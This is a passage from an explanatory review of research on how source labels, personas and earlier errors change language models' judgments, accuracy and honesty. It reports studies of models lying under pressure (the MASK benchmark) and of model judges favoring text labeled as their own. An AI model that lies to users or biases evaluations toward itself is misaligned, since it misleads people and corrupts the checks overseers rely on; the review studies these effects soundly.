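Labels can also help a model store useful knowledge when its training data contains junk. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on a mixture of useful facts and junk. In one case, the junk cut the amount of useful knowledge a model stored by a factor of 20. When they put the same special token before every piece of useful text, the loss shrank to a factor of two. Repeating the useful facts 300 times without the token still left a threefold loss. Nothing told the model that the token marked good text, so it must have learned this in training. They compare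 the token to the domain name wikipedia.org at the start of every Wikipedia paragraph, although their experiment had only two sources and the real web has millions of mixed quality.

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, studied sources that make the same kind of claim but differ in accuracy. They replaced famous people's names with random aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements such as "xyz is Cleopatra" and on questions and answers about xyz. Each statement began with one of two random strings, which served as the sources' names. The first source's statements always agreed with the answers, and the second's never did.

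A second round of training used new statements from both sources and no questions. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues then asked about the new aliases, the model's answers agreed with the first source's statements more often than with the second's. The difference was small but consistent over 20 repetitions. It first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters and grew with model size.

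The model had therefore learned something about each source that no single document stated, and it applied this to new claims under the same name. The experiment with the invented writer Hale would require this as part of the task, but with an unsigned passage instead of the explicit labels used here.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tested a third source, whose name the model had never seen. When they asked directly whom an alias stood for, the model did better on the new source's statements than on those of the source that had always been right. They could not explain this. The model may have mostly learned to discount the unreliable source, which would explain the gap between the two original sources but not why the model did better on the new source than on the reliable one.

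### The same statement under different bylines

A label can also change how a model grades a text, even when the words stay the same. In *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and a model from Mistral each write 50 short statements on each of 24 topics, including lockdowns, health care, Taiwan and the war in Ukraine. Each model then rated its agreement with all 4,800 statements, from 0% to 100%, under ten conditions, which produced 192,000 ratings. In one condition, the prompt named no source. In the others, it attributed the statement to "a person", to a person from China, France or the USA, to an unspecified language model, or to one of the four models by name.

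When no source was named, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of writer and judge. Attributing the statements to a person from China lowered agreement in all four models. DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, had the largest overall drop, at 6.2 points. On politics and international relations, the drop was 24.4 points for DeepSeek Reasoner, 14.2 for Grok 2 and 2.6 for o3-mini. Mistral's drop of 4.5 points was not statistically significant.

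Germani and Spitale propose that the models rated each statement from the viewpoint they expected of its author. In one example, DeepSeek Reasoner rated its agreement with a statement in favor of Taiwan's independence at 85% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from a person from China, on the grounds that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle. Similarly, Grok 2 rated its agreement with a defense of universal public health care at 95% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from a person from the USA, because the proposal did not match the American system. A general dislike of Chinese authors doesn't explain the pattern, since agreement did not visibly drop on environmental topics, and on the war in Gaza DeepSeek Reasoner agreed slightly more when the author was supposedly Chinese.

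If this explanation is right, the models confused whether a statement is correct with whether this person would make it. A model trained to predict text has learned a great deal about what different people are likely to say. But an opinion isn't less likely to be true because it is unexpected from the person giving it. People often give more credit to someone who speaks against their own side, because that person has less reason to say it unless they mean it.

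The examples with a score of zero were hand-picked, and the models are now well over a year old. Agreement started above 90%, so labels had much more room to lower the ratings than to raise them. Some effects were statistically significant only because the sample was so large. For example, Grok 2 agreed just 0.3 points less with statements attributed to a language model than with unlabeled ones.

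### Do model judges favor their own writing?

Developers often use a model to grade its own output or that of other models, because this is much cheaper than paying people. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested whether such judges are neutral. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarized news articles and then compared pairs of summaries without being told who had written them. If two models applied the same standard, their probabilities of preferring their own summary to the other's would add up to 1. For every pair of models, the sum was more than 1.

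Panickssery and colleagues suspected that models judging summaries favored their own because they recognized them. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to be better or worse at recognizing their own summaries, the preference rose and fell with that ability. They also labeled each summary with its source and then swapped the labels. On one of two sets of articles, the GPT models switched their preference to the summary labeled as their own. The swap had no clear effect on their choices for the other set, or on Llama 2's choices. The judges were also unreliable, since GPT-4 reversed 25% of its choices when the order of the two summaries was swapped, and Llama 2 reversed 89%.

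A judge may also prefer its own answer because that answer is better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores with those of three outside models. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) uses questions with checkable answers and reports that much of the self-preference in capable models is justified. But when those models were wrong, they favored their own answers more strongly than weaker models did.

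Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that even this last result could be misleading. A judge that got a question wrong probably finds it hard, so it may choose badly between any two answers to it. Their control replaces the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question:

self-preference = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer)

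Both cases use the same better answer as the alternative. When this test was applied to repetitions of four earlier studies, with 37,448 comparisons in all, an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference disappeared.

| Judge | Task | Picked its own inferior answer | Excess over another model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Exam questions | 35.5% | 0.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Exam questions | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
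| Llama 3.3 70B | Exam questions | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |
| GPT-3.5 | News summaries | 46.8% | −22.2 points |

The last two rows, which repeat Panickssery and colleagues' task, show a negative bias, but this may be an overcorrection. Roytburg and colleagues matched summaries only by whether GPT-5 judged them worse than the same rival, so another model's losing summary might still be better than GPT-4's. The large positive values for the bigger Qwen and Llama models are harder to dismiss, because exam questions have definite answers.

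### Separating the label from the text

The clearest experiment on this question is in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each chose 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200 sentences, 30 times. The judges rated these selections, which contained no model's wording and therefore no model's writing style. A simple classifier could still identify which model made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

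When the judges were not told who had made a selection, seven of the ten gave their own selections higher scores on average. Kimi K2.6 scored its own 1.09 points higher on a seven-point scale, but nearly all the other judges also rated Kimi's selections highly. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores, the average self-preference fell to 0.003 points.

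They then took pairs of selections that the judge had rated about equally, one by the judge and one by another model. They showed each selection once labeled "your own selection" and once labeled "another language model".

| | Labeled as the judge's own | Labeled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's own selection | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model's selection | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the score by 0.43 points, while the true source made almost no difference. Compared with their unlabeled ratings, six judges scored selections higher when they were labeled "own" and lower when they were labeled "other". Claude Opus 4.7 only raised its scores for "own" selections, and GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for "other" ones. When the test was repeated with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility ratings by 0.1.

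These labels don't name a model, which matters because a model's reputation can affect the scores a text gets. Chae and colleagues describe an earlier study by Saraf and colleagues in which the label "Claude" raised three judges' scores and "Gemini" lowered them. That made Claude look biased toward itself and Gemini biased against itself.

The effect of an "own" label varies. In Germani and Spitale's study, three of the four models agreed less with statements when told they had written them than when told nothing about who wrote them. Those models were older, and they were asked how much they agreed with an opinion rather than how good the text was.

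A stated label can clearly bias a judge, but it is much less certain that judges act on authorship they infer themselves. Chae and colleagues didn't check whether their judges could recognize their own selections, and they removed the style a judge would normally recognize them by. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites two studies that found judges also favor models from their own family, and one of those studies adjusted for quality.

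### When should a source count?

It is often right to trust one source more than another. For a claim that is either true or false,

odds(true | text, source) = odds(true | source) × likelihood ratio of the text

where the likelihood ratio now compares a true claim with a false one instead of comparing two authors. This assumes that the text is equally good evidence whoever wrote it. Suppose that one source is right 95% of the time and another 60%, so their starting odds are 19 to 1 and 1.5 to 1. If the text itself supports the claim by 4 to 1, the final odds are 76 to 1 and 6 to 1, or probabilities of 99% and 86%. The same words deserve different degrees of belief. But if the reader can check the argument so well that the text supports the claim by 1,000 to 1, both probabilities are above 99.9% and the source hardly matters.

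Readers should therefore rely on a label most when they can't check the claim, and ignore it when everything relevant is on the page. Chae and colleagues' judges could see all 20 ingredients and had already scored the selections as equal, so the 0.43-point shift is a bias. *Media Source Matters More Than Content* (Dai, Cao et al., 2025) reports that a news article's outlet has more influence than its content on whether models cite it. That could also be a bias, or it could be a sensible response to differences in the outlets' accuracy.

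Swapping the labels on identical text shows whether a label has an effect, but that effect could come from either bias or justified trust in one source. To tell which, researchers need claims they know to be true or false and sources whose accuracy they control. They can then show the model each claim under both names and compare its change in confidence with the change the formula gives. A model whose confidence shifts further than that is biased, even if it favors the more accurate source.

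Krasheninnikov and colleagues come closest to this, because they set each source's accuracy themselves. In one version, the good source was sometimes wrong and the bad one sometimes right. When such exceptions were rare, the model absorbed the good source's false statements more than the bad source's true ones, even though its training also included answers that contradicted the false statements. It had sensibly learned to favor the source that was usually right, but relied on that rule too heavily. None of the studies of model judges described here ran such a test.

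A press release about Germani and Spitale's study, distributed by the science news service idw, recommends asking a model the same question with and without the source and treating a changed answer as a warning. The remedy is to leave the name out when a model grades an essay or a research proposal, but leaving the source off a medical claim that the model cannot check would remove some of the best evidence it has.

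## Do cues of expertise or incompetence change how well a model performs?

On the invented forum, an impressive byline raised the predictor's expected accuracy from 63.5% to about 84%, and a single mistake removed most of that gain. In experiments on real models, cues of incompetence have lowered performance much more reliably than cues of expertise have raised it.

Early evidence that cues of incompetence can harm performance came from Codex, a family of models that OpenAI made in 2021 by training GPT-3 further on public code. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) put example solutions before each programming problem. Some examples contained subtle bugs, such as an off-by-one count, so the code would often run but give a wrong answer. Codex wrote worse code after these examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with model size.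 Telling it to write correct code helped only a little. Codex also did worse with no examples than with correct ones.

The mixture formula explains all of this fairly well. In the training data, buggy code tends to be followed by more buggy code, so bugs shift the posterior toward careless programmers. With no examples, the model writes like an average programmer. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) points out that larger versions of Codex produced more correct code overall than smaller ones, even after buggy examples, but fell further below their own performance after good examples.

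The bugs may have confused the model simply because they were unusual input. Chen and colleagues thought this unlikely, since the training data contained plenty of poor code and they had chosen a common kind of bug. Their argument is reasonable, but they didn't test it with correct examples that were equally unusual.

Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, tested whether cues of expertise improve a model's performance. They gave Vicuna-13B, a small open chat model, multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, and asked which answer it would choose if it were a certain kind of expert. It did best as an expert in the question's subject, worse as one in a neighboring subject, and worst as one in an unrelated field. They also had ChatGPT describe types of car as people of various ages, then had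 an image-recognition model match photographs to the descriptions. The image-recognition model picked the right car about 4% of the time when ChatGPT wrote as a two-year-old and 54.9% when it wrote as a 20-year-old.

These results show that a persona can suppress knowledge, but they are weak evidence that a persona can bring out more of it. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, note that Salewski and colleagues had no control condition without a persona. (Salewski and colleagues did test neutral personas, such as "average student".) The right expert persona may therefore have done better than the wrong one only because the wrong one lowered performance.

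### Comparing expert prompts with a plain question

The best-known test with such a control is *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025). It covered six models from OpenAI and Google, including GPT-4o, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The questions were the 198 in GPQA Diamond, which are hard even for people with doctorates in the field, and 300 on engineering, law and chemistry from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. One prompt gave only the question, eight added a "world-class expert" persona, and three added a persona with little knowledge (a layperson, a young child or a toddler). Basil and colleagues asked each question 25 times under each prompt.

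On GPQA Diamond, no expert persona reliably improved any model's accuracy over the plain question. On MMLU-Pro, expert personas gave five of the six models no significant gain. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which improved with all five expert personas tried on that benchmark, including by 8.9 percentage points with the engineer persona. All three low-knowledge personas lowered o4-mini's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, and the toddler persona also lowered GPT-4o's. But Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 9.8 points higher with the young child persona, which could be luck given the dozens of comparisons made.

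Basil and colleagues included GPQA's standard system prompt even with the plain question, and that prompt tells the model that it is "a very intelligent assistant". Their experiment therefore tested whether adding a claim of expertise to a general claim of intelligence improves performance, which it mostly didn't.

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) tested six open models and found that expert personas lowered accuracy. Accuracy on MMLU was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with a very short expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, a model correctly answered that the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice is 35/36. With a math-expert persona, it started by counting nine outcomes and got the answer wrong.

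The same personas improved some other kinds of work. On MT-Bench, where another model grades written answers from 1 to 10, they raised scores by 0.65 for extracting information and 0.60 for science questions, but lowered coding scores by 0.65. Hu, Rostami and Thomason argue that a persona helps with what a model learned in post-training, such as format and tone, and interferes with recalling what it learned in pre-training. This explanation fits many of their results, but it fits the gain on science questions only if the grader was rewarding presentation.

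*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured such tradeoffs separately. GPT-4o mini answered 1,140 open-ended questions in six fields, and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers from 1 to 5 without being shown which prompt had produced them. One prompt named a general expert in the field, and another gave a specialist role that software had picked for the question from a list of 38.

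| Score | No role | General expert | Selected specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of expertise | 3.638 | 3.823 | 3.923 |
| Clarity | 4.896 | 4.716 | 4.550 |
| Accuracy | 4.054 | 4.052 | 4.005 |
| Average of all six scores | 4.390 | 4.373 | 4.382 |

The averages are almost identical because the gains in depth and the losses in clarity nearly cancel out. The selected specialist scored slightly higher than no role on requests for advice (4.403 against 4.376) but lower on requests for an explanation (4.319 against 4.435). The accuracy scores come only from Claude Haiku's ratings, so they are weaker evidence than the exam results.

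*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the newest models, using roles that real users had assigned to chatbots. Each request came in two versions, identical except that only one included a phrase such as "as a data scientist". Both contained strict requirements that software could check, such as answering in exactly eight sentences. The table shows how much adding the role changed each score, in percentage points of its scale.

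| Model | Depth of expertise | Complete, usable output | Strict requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +10.2 | −20.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −4.7 | −17.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | +3.9 | −29.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.3 | +16.1 | −28.9 |

The last column shows a surprisingly large loss in performance from a few extra words. It also conflicts with Hu, Rostami and Thomason's claim that personas help models follow a required format. Their evidence came from grades given by a model, which may favor answers that look well organized, while Ji and colleagues checked the requirements mechanically.

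The gains in depth are less certain, because Qwen3.5-397B was both the main judge and one of the models tested. Scores from three other companies' judges also showed gains in depth on a sample of the answers, but differed on whether roles made the answers more correct. Roles also led to more unsupported statistics and names, mainly by making the answers longer.

These models are already behind the current flagships, but their results suggest that a role still changes the content of an answer. Its effect on accuracy may be shrinking. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) reports that switching among ten personas changed leading models' accuracy by at most 0.8 points.

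### Why low-knowledge prompts do more harm than expert prompts do good

The mixture formula predicts this asymmetry if a chat model already writes like an expert. That is plausible because developers reward correct answers in post-training. Suppose the model gives "expert" a probability of 98% before it sees any cue, and experts are still right 95% of the time and others 60%.

| Cue | Likelihood ratio for "expert" | Probability of "expert" | Expected accuracy |
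|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 98% | 94.3% |
| Expert | 20 | 99.9% | 95.0% |
| Mild novice | 1/20 | 71% | 84.9% |
| Strong novice | 1/100 | 33% | 71.5% |

The expert cue that raised performance by about 20 points on the original forum now raises it by only 0.7, because an expert author is already almost certain. A novice cue of equal strength lowers it by 9.4 points. Karvonen's chess model showed a similar asymmetry when steered from the standard starting position.

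This doesn't prove that chat models work this way, because the 98% is invented and other explanations predict the same pattern. The formula also predicts that expert cues help more in models whose default is less expert, but the evidence for this is poor. In the Igbo study, the small model Llama 3.1 8B gained an average of 10.4 points from persona prompts. The professor helped most, at 12.8 points, but even the least helpful persona added 8.1, so most of the gain had nothing to do with expertise. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that larger models gained more than smaller ones from experts tailored to each question. If larger models already write more like experts, this is the opposite of what the formula predicts.

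A simpler explanation is that the model treats the persona as an instruction to act ignorant. In Basil and colleagues' prompts, the child persona "sometimes mixes things up" and the toddler persona believes that the moon is made of cheese, so a model that follows the prompt well should get things wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash also took its role literally when the prompt made it an expert in an unrelated field. It declined to answer in an average of 10.56 of the 25 attempts at each question, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise.

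"You are a layperson" is both an instruction and a cue about the author, so it is hard to tell whether the model is following the instruction or inferring an author. A cleaner test would put the cue in text that contains no instruction, such as a clumsy answer to an earlier question, and then request the best possible answer to the next one.

Personas might also just distract the model. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested nine open models on 27 tasks, using personas with irrelevant details such as a name or a favorite color. Someone's favorite color is almost unrelated to their skill at algebra, so the formula predicts almost no effect. Yet these details often lowered accuracy, in the worst case by almost 30 points. That figure exaggerates the typical effect because they reported the worst of 12 names or six colors for each task, but irrelevant personas also lowered accuracy on average.

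Distraction is the only one of the three explanations that accounts for expert personas lowering accuracy, and it fits with longer personas lowering MMLU scores more. But it can't be the whole explanation, because in Basil and colleagues' tests, personas that implied more ignorance did more harm. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that accuracy rose by an average of 0.7 points with each step in a persona's education, from uneducated to graduate level. Models evidently respond to how much a persona is supposed to know, though the effect in the second study was small.

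### Do mistakes in the context still lower quality?

A mistake in earlier text is a better test than a persona, because it doesn't instruct the model to do anything. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of common words, each paired with a number. On every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers edited the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, then checked its accuracy on turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

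Models did worse when their history contained more planted errors. Those with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a clean history, so length alone barely hurt them, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy. This matches the formula's prediction that a model's own errors make further errors more likely once they are in its context.

The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models reasoned before answering: they were equally accurate whether the history was right or entirely wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to solve the task instead of continuing the text, or that the models may have worked out each turn afresh, since their reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. Most leading models now reason in this way, so errors in a conversation probably matter less than they did for Codex. But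 a running total is easy to recompute, whereas a model that builds on a long report or program can't start again at every step.

Recent models still copy bugs from code they are asked to reuse. In *Coding in a Bubble?* (2026), four models from 2024 and 2025 adapted existing code to a new program. Some of the code was correct by itself but wrong for the new program. For instance, it drew five numbers for a game that needs four. The models passed the tests about 55% of the time, and about 71% when blanks replaced the faulty parts. In nearly 60% of a sample of failures, the model had copied the bug unchanged, giving its tokens an average probability of 98%.

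This looks more like reliance on the supplied code than imitation of a bad programmer. The models did better with code that was visibly wrong, although visible errors are the stronger sign of incompetence. But the task was to adapt the code, so a visible error also showed what to fix. Each model also did worst on bugs it had written itself, perhaps because they most resembled the code it would normally write.

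Code models can also produce bugs without any cue from the context. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) reports that code models reproduced known bugs more often than the corresponding fixes, even though their training data contained more fixes.

None of these experiments separates amateur style from actual errors, so they may show only that models write more bugs after reading buggy code. To test the effect of style alone, researchers could take correct programs and add clumsy variable names, uneven spacing and naive comments, then check that the programs still run properly. If a model wrote more bugs after these versions than after tidy versions of the same programs, it would be responding to the programmer's apparent skill.

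### Can a model exceed its best source?

If a model imitates people, it seems that even the best cue could only make it as good as the best person it imitates. On the invented forum, that limit is 95%. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proved a version of this. Suppose that every move in a set of chess games comes from one of several players, each equally likely to have made it. A model that perfectly learns the mixture and draws moves at random from it gets the average of the players' results, which can't be higher than the best player's result.

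The limit disappears if the software favors the most probable moves. It can do so by lowering the temperature T, a setting that changes the probability P of each option before the draw:

new probability of an option = P^(1/T) / sum of P^(1/T) over all options

At T = 1, the probabilities don't change. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely option approaches 100%. Suppose that 40% of players find the best move in a position, and the others split evenly among three different blunders, at 20% each. A model that samples at T = 1 finds the best move 40% of the time. This rises to 57% at T = 0.5, 84% at T = 0.25, and nearly 100% as T approaches zero.

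Lowering the temperature works like a majority vote among the players. They make different mistakes, so each mistake gets few votes while the right move gets many. The vote fails when many players make the same mistake. If 45% of players make the same blunder and 40% find the best move, lowering the temperature toward zero makes the blunder nearly certain.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by training small models on Lichess games between players rated up to a set limit. At a temperature near zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. Most of the improvement came from a few positions where the model avoided a serious blunder. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to stronger players' moves being less varied. In their view, a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500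 player who makes random errors, but a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player in the same way.

A model can also exceed each of its sources by combining their knowledge. If a doctor and a lawyer are each right 95% of the time in their own field and 50% in the other's, each averages 72.5% on an even mix of questions. A model that recognizes who would answer each question, and gives that person's answer, scores 95%. Zhang and colleagues' limit doesn't apply, because it assumes that every source is equally likely whatever the question. They mention this possibility but don't analyze it.

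A prompt may therefore work better if it cues a skilled group rather than one person. "A careful statistician" could describe many people, who can outvote one another's mistakes, whereas naming a particular statistician brings in that person's errors too. This follows from the arithmetic, but Zhang and colleagues did not test it on prompts.

Neither method produces an idea that was beyond all of the sources, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim otherwise. Models that learn from results instead of imitation don't have this limit. AlphaZero, for example, became stronger than earlier champion chess programs by playing against itself. Today's language models also receive rewards for correct answers in training, so they aren't limited to what their best human source could do.

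### Advice for writing prompts

A role is worth assigning when the answer should have a particular voice, viewpoint or level of detail. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, assigning the selected specialist role scored best in medicine and psychology, where people often want careful advice, but the plain question scored higher in finance, law, science and technology. The evidence gives no good reason to expect that telling a model "You are a world-class physicist" will make its answer to a factual question more accurate.

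When assigning a role, it is better to leave out irrelevant biography and avoid roles from the wrong field. It also matters whether a prompt describes the writer or the reader. "Explain this to a seven-year-old" calls for simple language from a knowledgeable writer, while "You are a seven-year-old" may also remove that knowledge from the answer, as it did when ChatGPT described cars.

A full description of the task can often replace a role. When Ji and colleagues added "as a data scientist" to a request for code that predicts sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries, the model added a method for handling rare cases and a warning that the usual fluids can be dangerous after a brain injury. A user who knows these points matter can ask for them directly. A role is more useful to someone who doesn't know what a specialist would consider, but that person is also less able to notice when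 the model invents such details.

The evidence for giving a model correct examples is stronger than the evidence for assigning it a flattering role, at least for code. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) concludes that correct, relevant examples can substantially reduce bugs, and Codex performed best after good examples. The examples need checking, because a model may copy their mistakes. When a conversation already contains several errors, it is often better to start a new one with a corrected summary. Sinha and colleagues found that removing earlier turns reduced the harm from previous errors in models that didn't reason before answering.

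Tone and accuracy need separate tests because a role can improve one and damage the other. An answer that sounds more expert may be no more accurate, and a single overall grade can hide the difference. Testers can run the same questions with and without the role, several times each, and score the answers against a key. Software can check length and format, and readers who don't know which prompt produced which answer can judge the tone. The question set should also be large, because a gain of three percentage points on 200 questions is only six more correct answers.

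## Do cues about the writer change whether a model tells the truth?

A model that gives a wrong answer while playing a toddler may still be able to give the right one. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether it can, so honesty tests compare the model's answer with the one it gives when nothing in the prompt favors a false answer.

The claim that coughing can stop a heart attack is false no matter who makes it, but a model can write the same sentence stating it in three different situations. If the model learned the myth as fact, it is making an honest mistake. If it normally rejects the myth but endorses it in a leaflet for a company that sells breathing lessons, it is contradicting its default answer. If it is writing lines for a character who believes the myth, it is portraying the character correctly.

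Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing pressures it to answer otherwise. The model is inaccurate if that belief is false, and it lies if it states something else to get someone to accept it as true. In situations that rewarded a false statement, ten well-known models lied 27% to 63% of the time, though these rates are out of date because the models are now old. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60), so a test of accuracy is a poor measure of honesty, and vice versa.

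### Why a text predictor repeats common errors

The mixture formula implies that a perfect predictor endorses a myth as often as the writers it imitates do, even if it has also learned the correct answer. If 30% of the people who write about the myth believe it, an opening that believers are 20 times more likely to write than non-believers raises the predictor's rate of endorsement from 30% to about 90%.

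*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced 817 questions written to elicit "imitative falsehoods", which are false answers that are probable in the training text. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 predicted seven years of bad luck, while the smallest replied only, "You smash a mirror." Larger versions gave fewer true answers overall, though Ren and colleagues note that this trend has since reversed.

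Lin and colleagues also put different texts before the questions. They counted "I have no comment" as true but not informative.

| Text before the question | True | True and informative |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 23.4% |
| Ordinary trivia with correct answers | 20.4% | 18.2% |
| Start of a blog post | 35.7% | 24.0% |
| Chat between two users | 47.5% | 23.3% |
| A careful professor's answers | 58.1% | 21.4% |
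| A conspiracy theorist's answers | 12.5% | 10.9% |

GPT-3 scored high on truthfulness with the professor prompt, but more than a third of its answers were true without being informative. That prompt also included an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. With no prompt at all, GPT-3 gave slightly more answers that were both true and informative.

The conspiracy prompt is better evidence about author cues because it contains no instructions, only three questions with answers about puppet masters, a satanic cabal and healing crystals. GPT-3 gave true and useful answers to 10.9% of questions after this prompt, compared with 18.2% after the trivia prompt, which has the same format. The comparison slightly understates how well GPT-3 did after the trivia prompt, because Lin and colleagues had discarded some questions that it answered correctly after that prompt. On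 questions they didn't filter this way, the average truth score was still lower after the conspiracy prompt, at 0.16 compared with 0.28. GPT-3 may have inferred that the writer was a conspiracy theorist, or simply continued the pattern of false answers.

### Do truthful writers form a recognizable group?

A model's training text includes both health agencies and conspiracy sites, mostly without labels for which is right. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, proposed an explanation for how a model could separate them anyway. Each source, or "agent", has its own beliefs and style, which they write as θ. Sources belong to groups, written as λ, and a group's members have features in common. Text x comes from two random draws:

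θ ~ p(θ | λ), then x ~ p(x | θ)

Joshi and colleagues use "persona" to mean a cluster of similar writers, not a single character. Personas add a level to the mixture formula. No source is right about everything, but if reliable doctors and reliable economists write alike, a model can predict that such a writer will answer correctly, even on a subject that writer never discusses in the training data.

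The hypothesis has two parts. First, models infer from the context whether the writer belongs to a truthful group, represent this internally and write accordingly. Second, they can do so only if truthful sources in the training text share features.

To test the first part, Joshi and colleagues gave questions from *TruthfulQA* to Alpaca, an early chat model. Using Alpaca's activations from before it began to answer, they trained probes to predict whether the answer would be truthful. The best probes scored above chance, at about 65% weighted F1 (a measure similar to accuracy). The probes improved as Alpaca read more of the question, and those that also had access to the answer did only slightly better.

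The question therefore contains some information about whether the answer will be true. But a probe could succeed by detecting difficult questions, or questions built on a false assumption, without any estimate of who is writing. Joshi and colleagues think the signal probably reflects style or false assumptions in the question.

They then fine-tuned Alpaca (trained it further) on some of the questions and tested it on others that required different facts. The table shows the percentage of answers that human judges considered truthful. The margins of error are at most about 8 points in the first column and 11 in the second.

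| Fine-tuning data | Unseen *TruthfulQA* questions | A separate set of misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| True answers | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| False answers | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| Ordinary trivia | 15.2% | 45.3% |
| Web search questions | 21.3% | 49.2% |

Learning that blood type doesn't determine personality can't teach a model about climate, so training on true answers must have changed something more general. Joshi and colleagues argue that it moved the model toward the truthful group. Training on a fifth of the data worked as well as training on four-fifths, which suggests that the model already had what it needed for this shift.

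The model may have learned a simpler lesson, to contradict the question, because many *TruthfulQA* questions contain a false assumption and the right answer is often "no". That would explain much of this, including why true answers helped so little on the separate set, where the 5-point gain is within the margin of error. It might also explain why ordinary trivia, whose answers are correct but rarely contradict anyone, made Alpaca less truthful. The effect of the false answers is harder to explain this way, because they clearly lowered truthfulness on both sets.

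### An arithmetic world with two kinds of source

To test the second part of the hypothesis, Joshi and colleagues needed to control the training data, so they trained small networks on invented arithmetic. Each line named a source and gave an equation, such as "A | 3 op 2 = 5". Every operator had two meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and they randomly chose one to count as true. Truthful sources used the true meaning at least 80% of the time, and untruthful sources used it at most 20% of the time.

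In one version of this world, two of the four sources were truthful about every operator and the other two about none. In the other version, each source was truthful about a different set of operators, so there was no truthful group. Probes trained on half of the operators predicted truthfulness on the other half better in the first version.

In a further experiment with seven sources and four operators, the network was given no examples of four "held-out" sources using the last operator. When the other sources formed groups, the network gave true answers on that operator for the held-out source that had been reliable on the other operators, and false answers for the unreliable one. Without groups, it gave false answers even for the most reliable held-out source, apparently because the source that most resembled it was wrong about that operator.

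The networks also seem to have computed both answers before giving one. Probes of the activations just before the answer recovered the true result 92% to 100% of the time and the false one 79% to 96%, whichever kind of source the line named, compared with at most 48% for the result of an unrelated operation. As on the invented forum, the right answer was available even when the network gave the wrong one.

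This is good evidence that a network can use similarities between sources to predict what one of them will claim. However, the network was given each source's name, as in a byline, so it did not have to infer the source from style. Chance also decided which meaning was "true", so swapping the labels would leave every equation unchanged. The network learned that sources fall into two groups, but it could not learn from the data which group was right.

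### Truth or the look of truthful sources

Joshi and colleagues leave open whether real models track truth or only features that truthful sources share, such as formal prose. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) removed style by training small networks on pairs of bare facts, such as a city's country and a politician's nationality. Both facts were correct in 99% of pairs, and both had random answers in the rest.

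The networks memorized the facts within about 1,000 training steps, but they didn't begin using the truth of the first fact to predict the second until about step 7,500. From then on, a false first fact lowered their confidence in the right answer to the second, and a probe could separate true pairs from false ones. A model can therefore learn to track accuracy without stylistic cues, as long as errors cluster.

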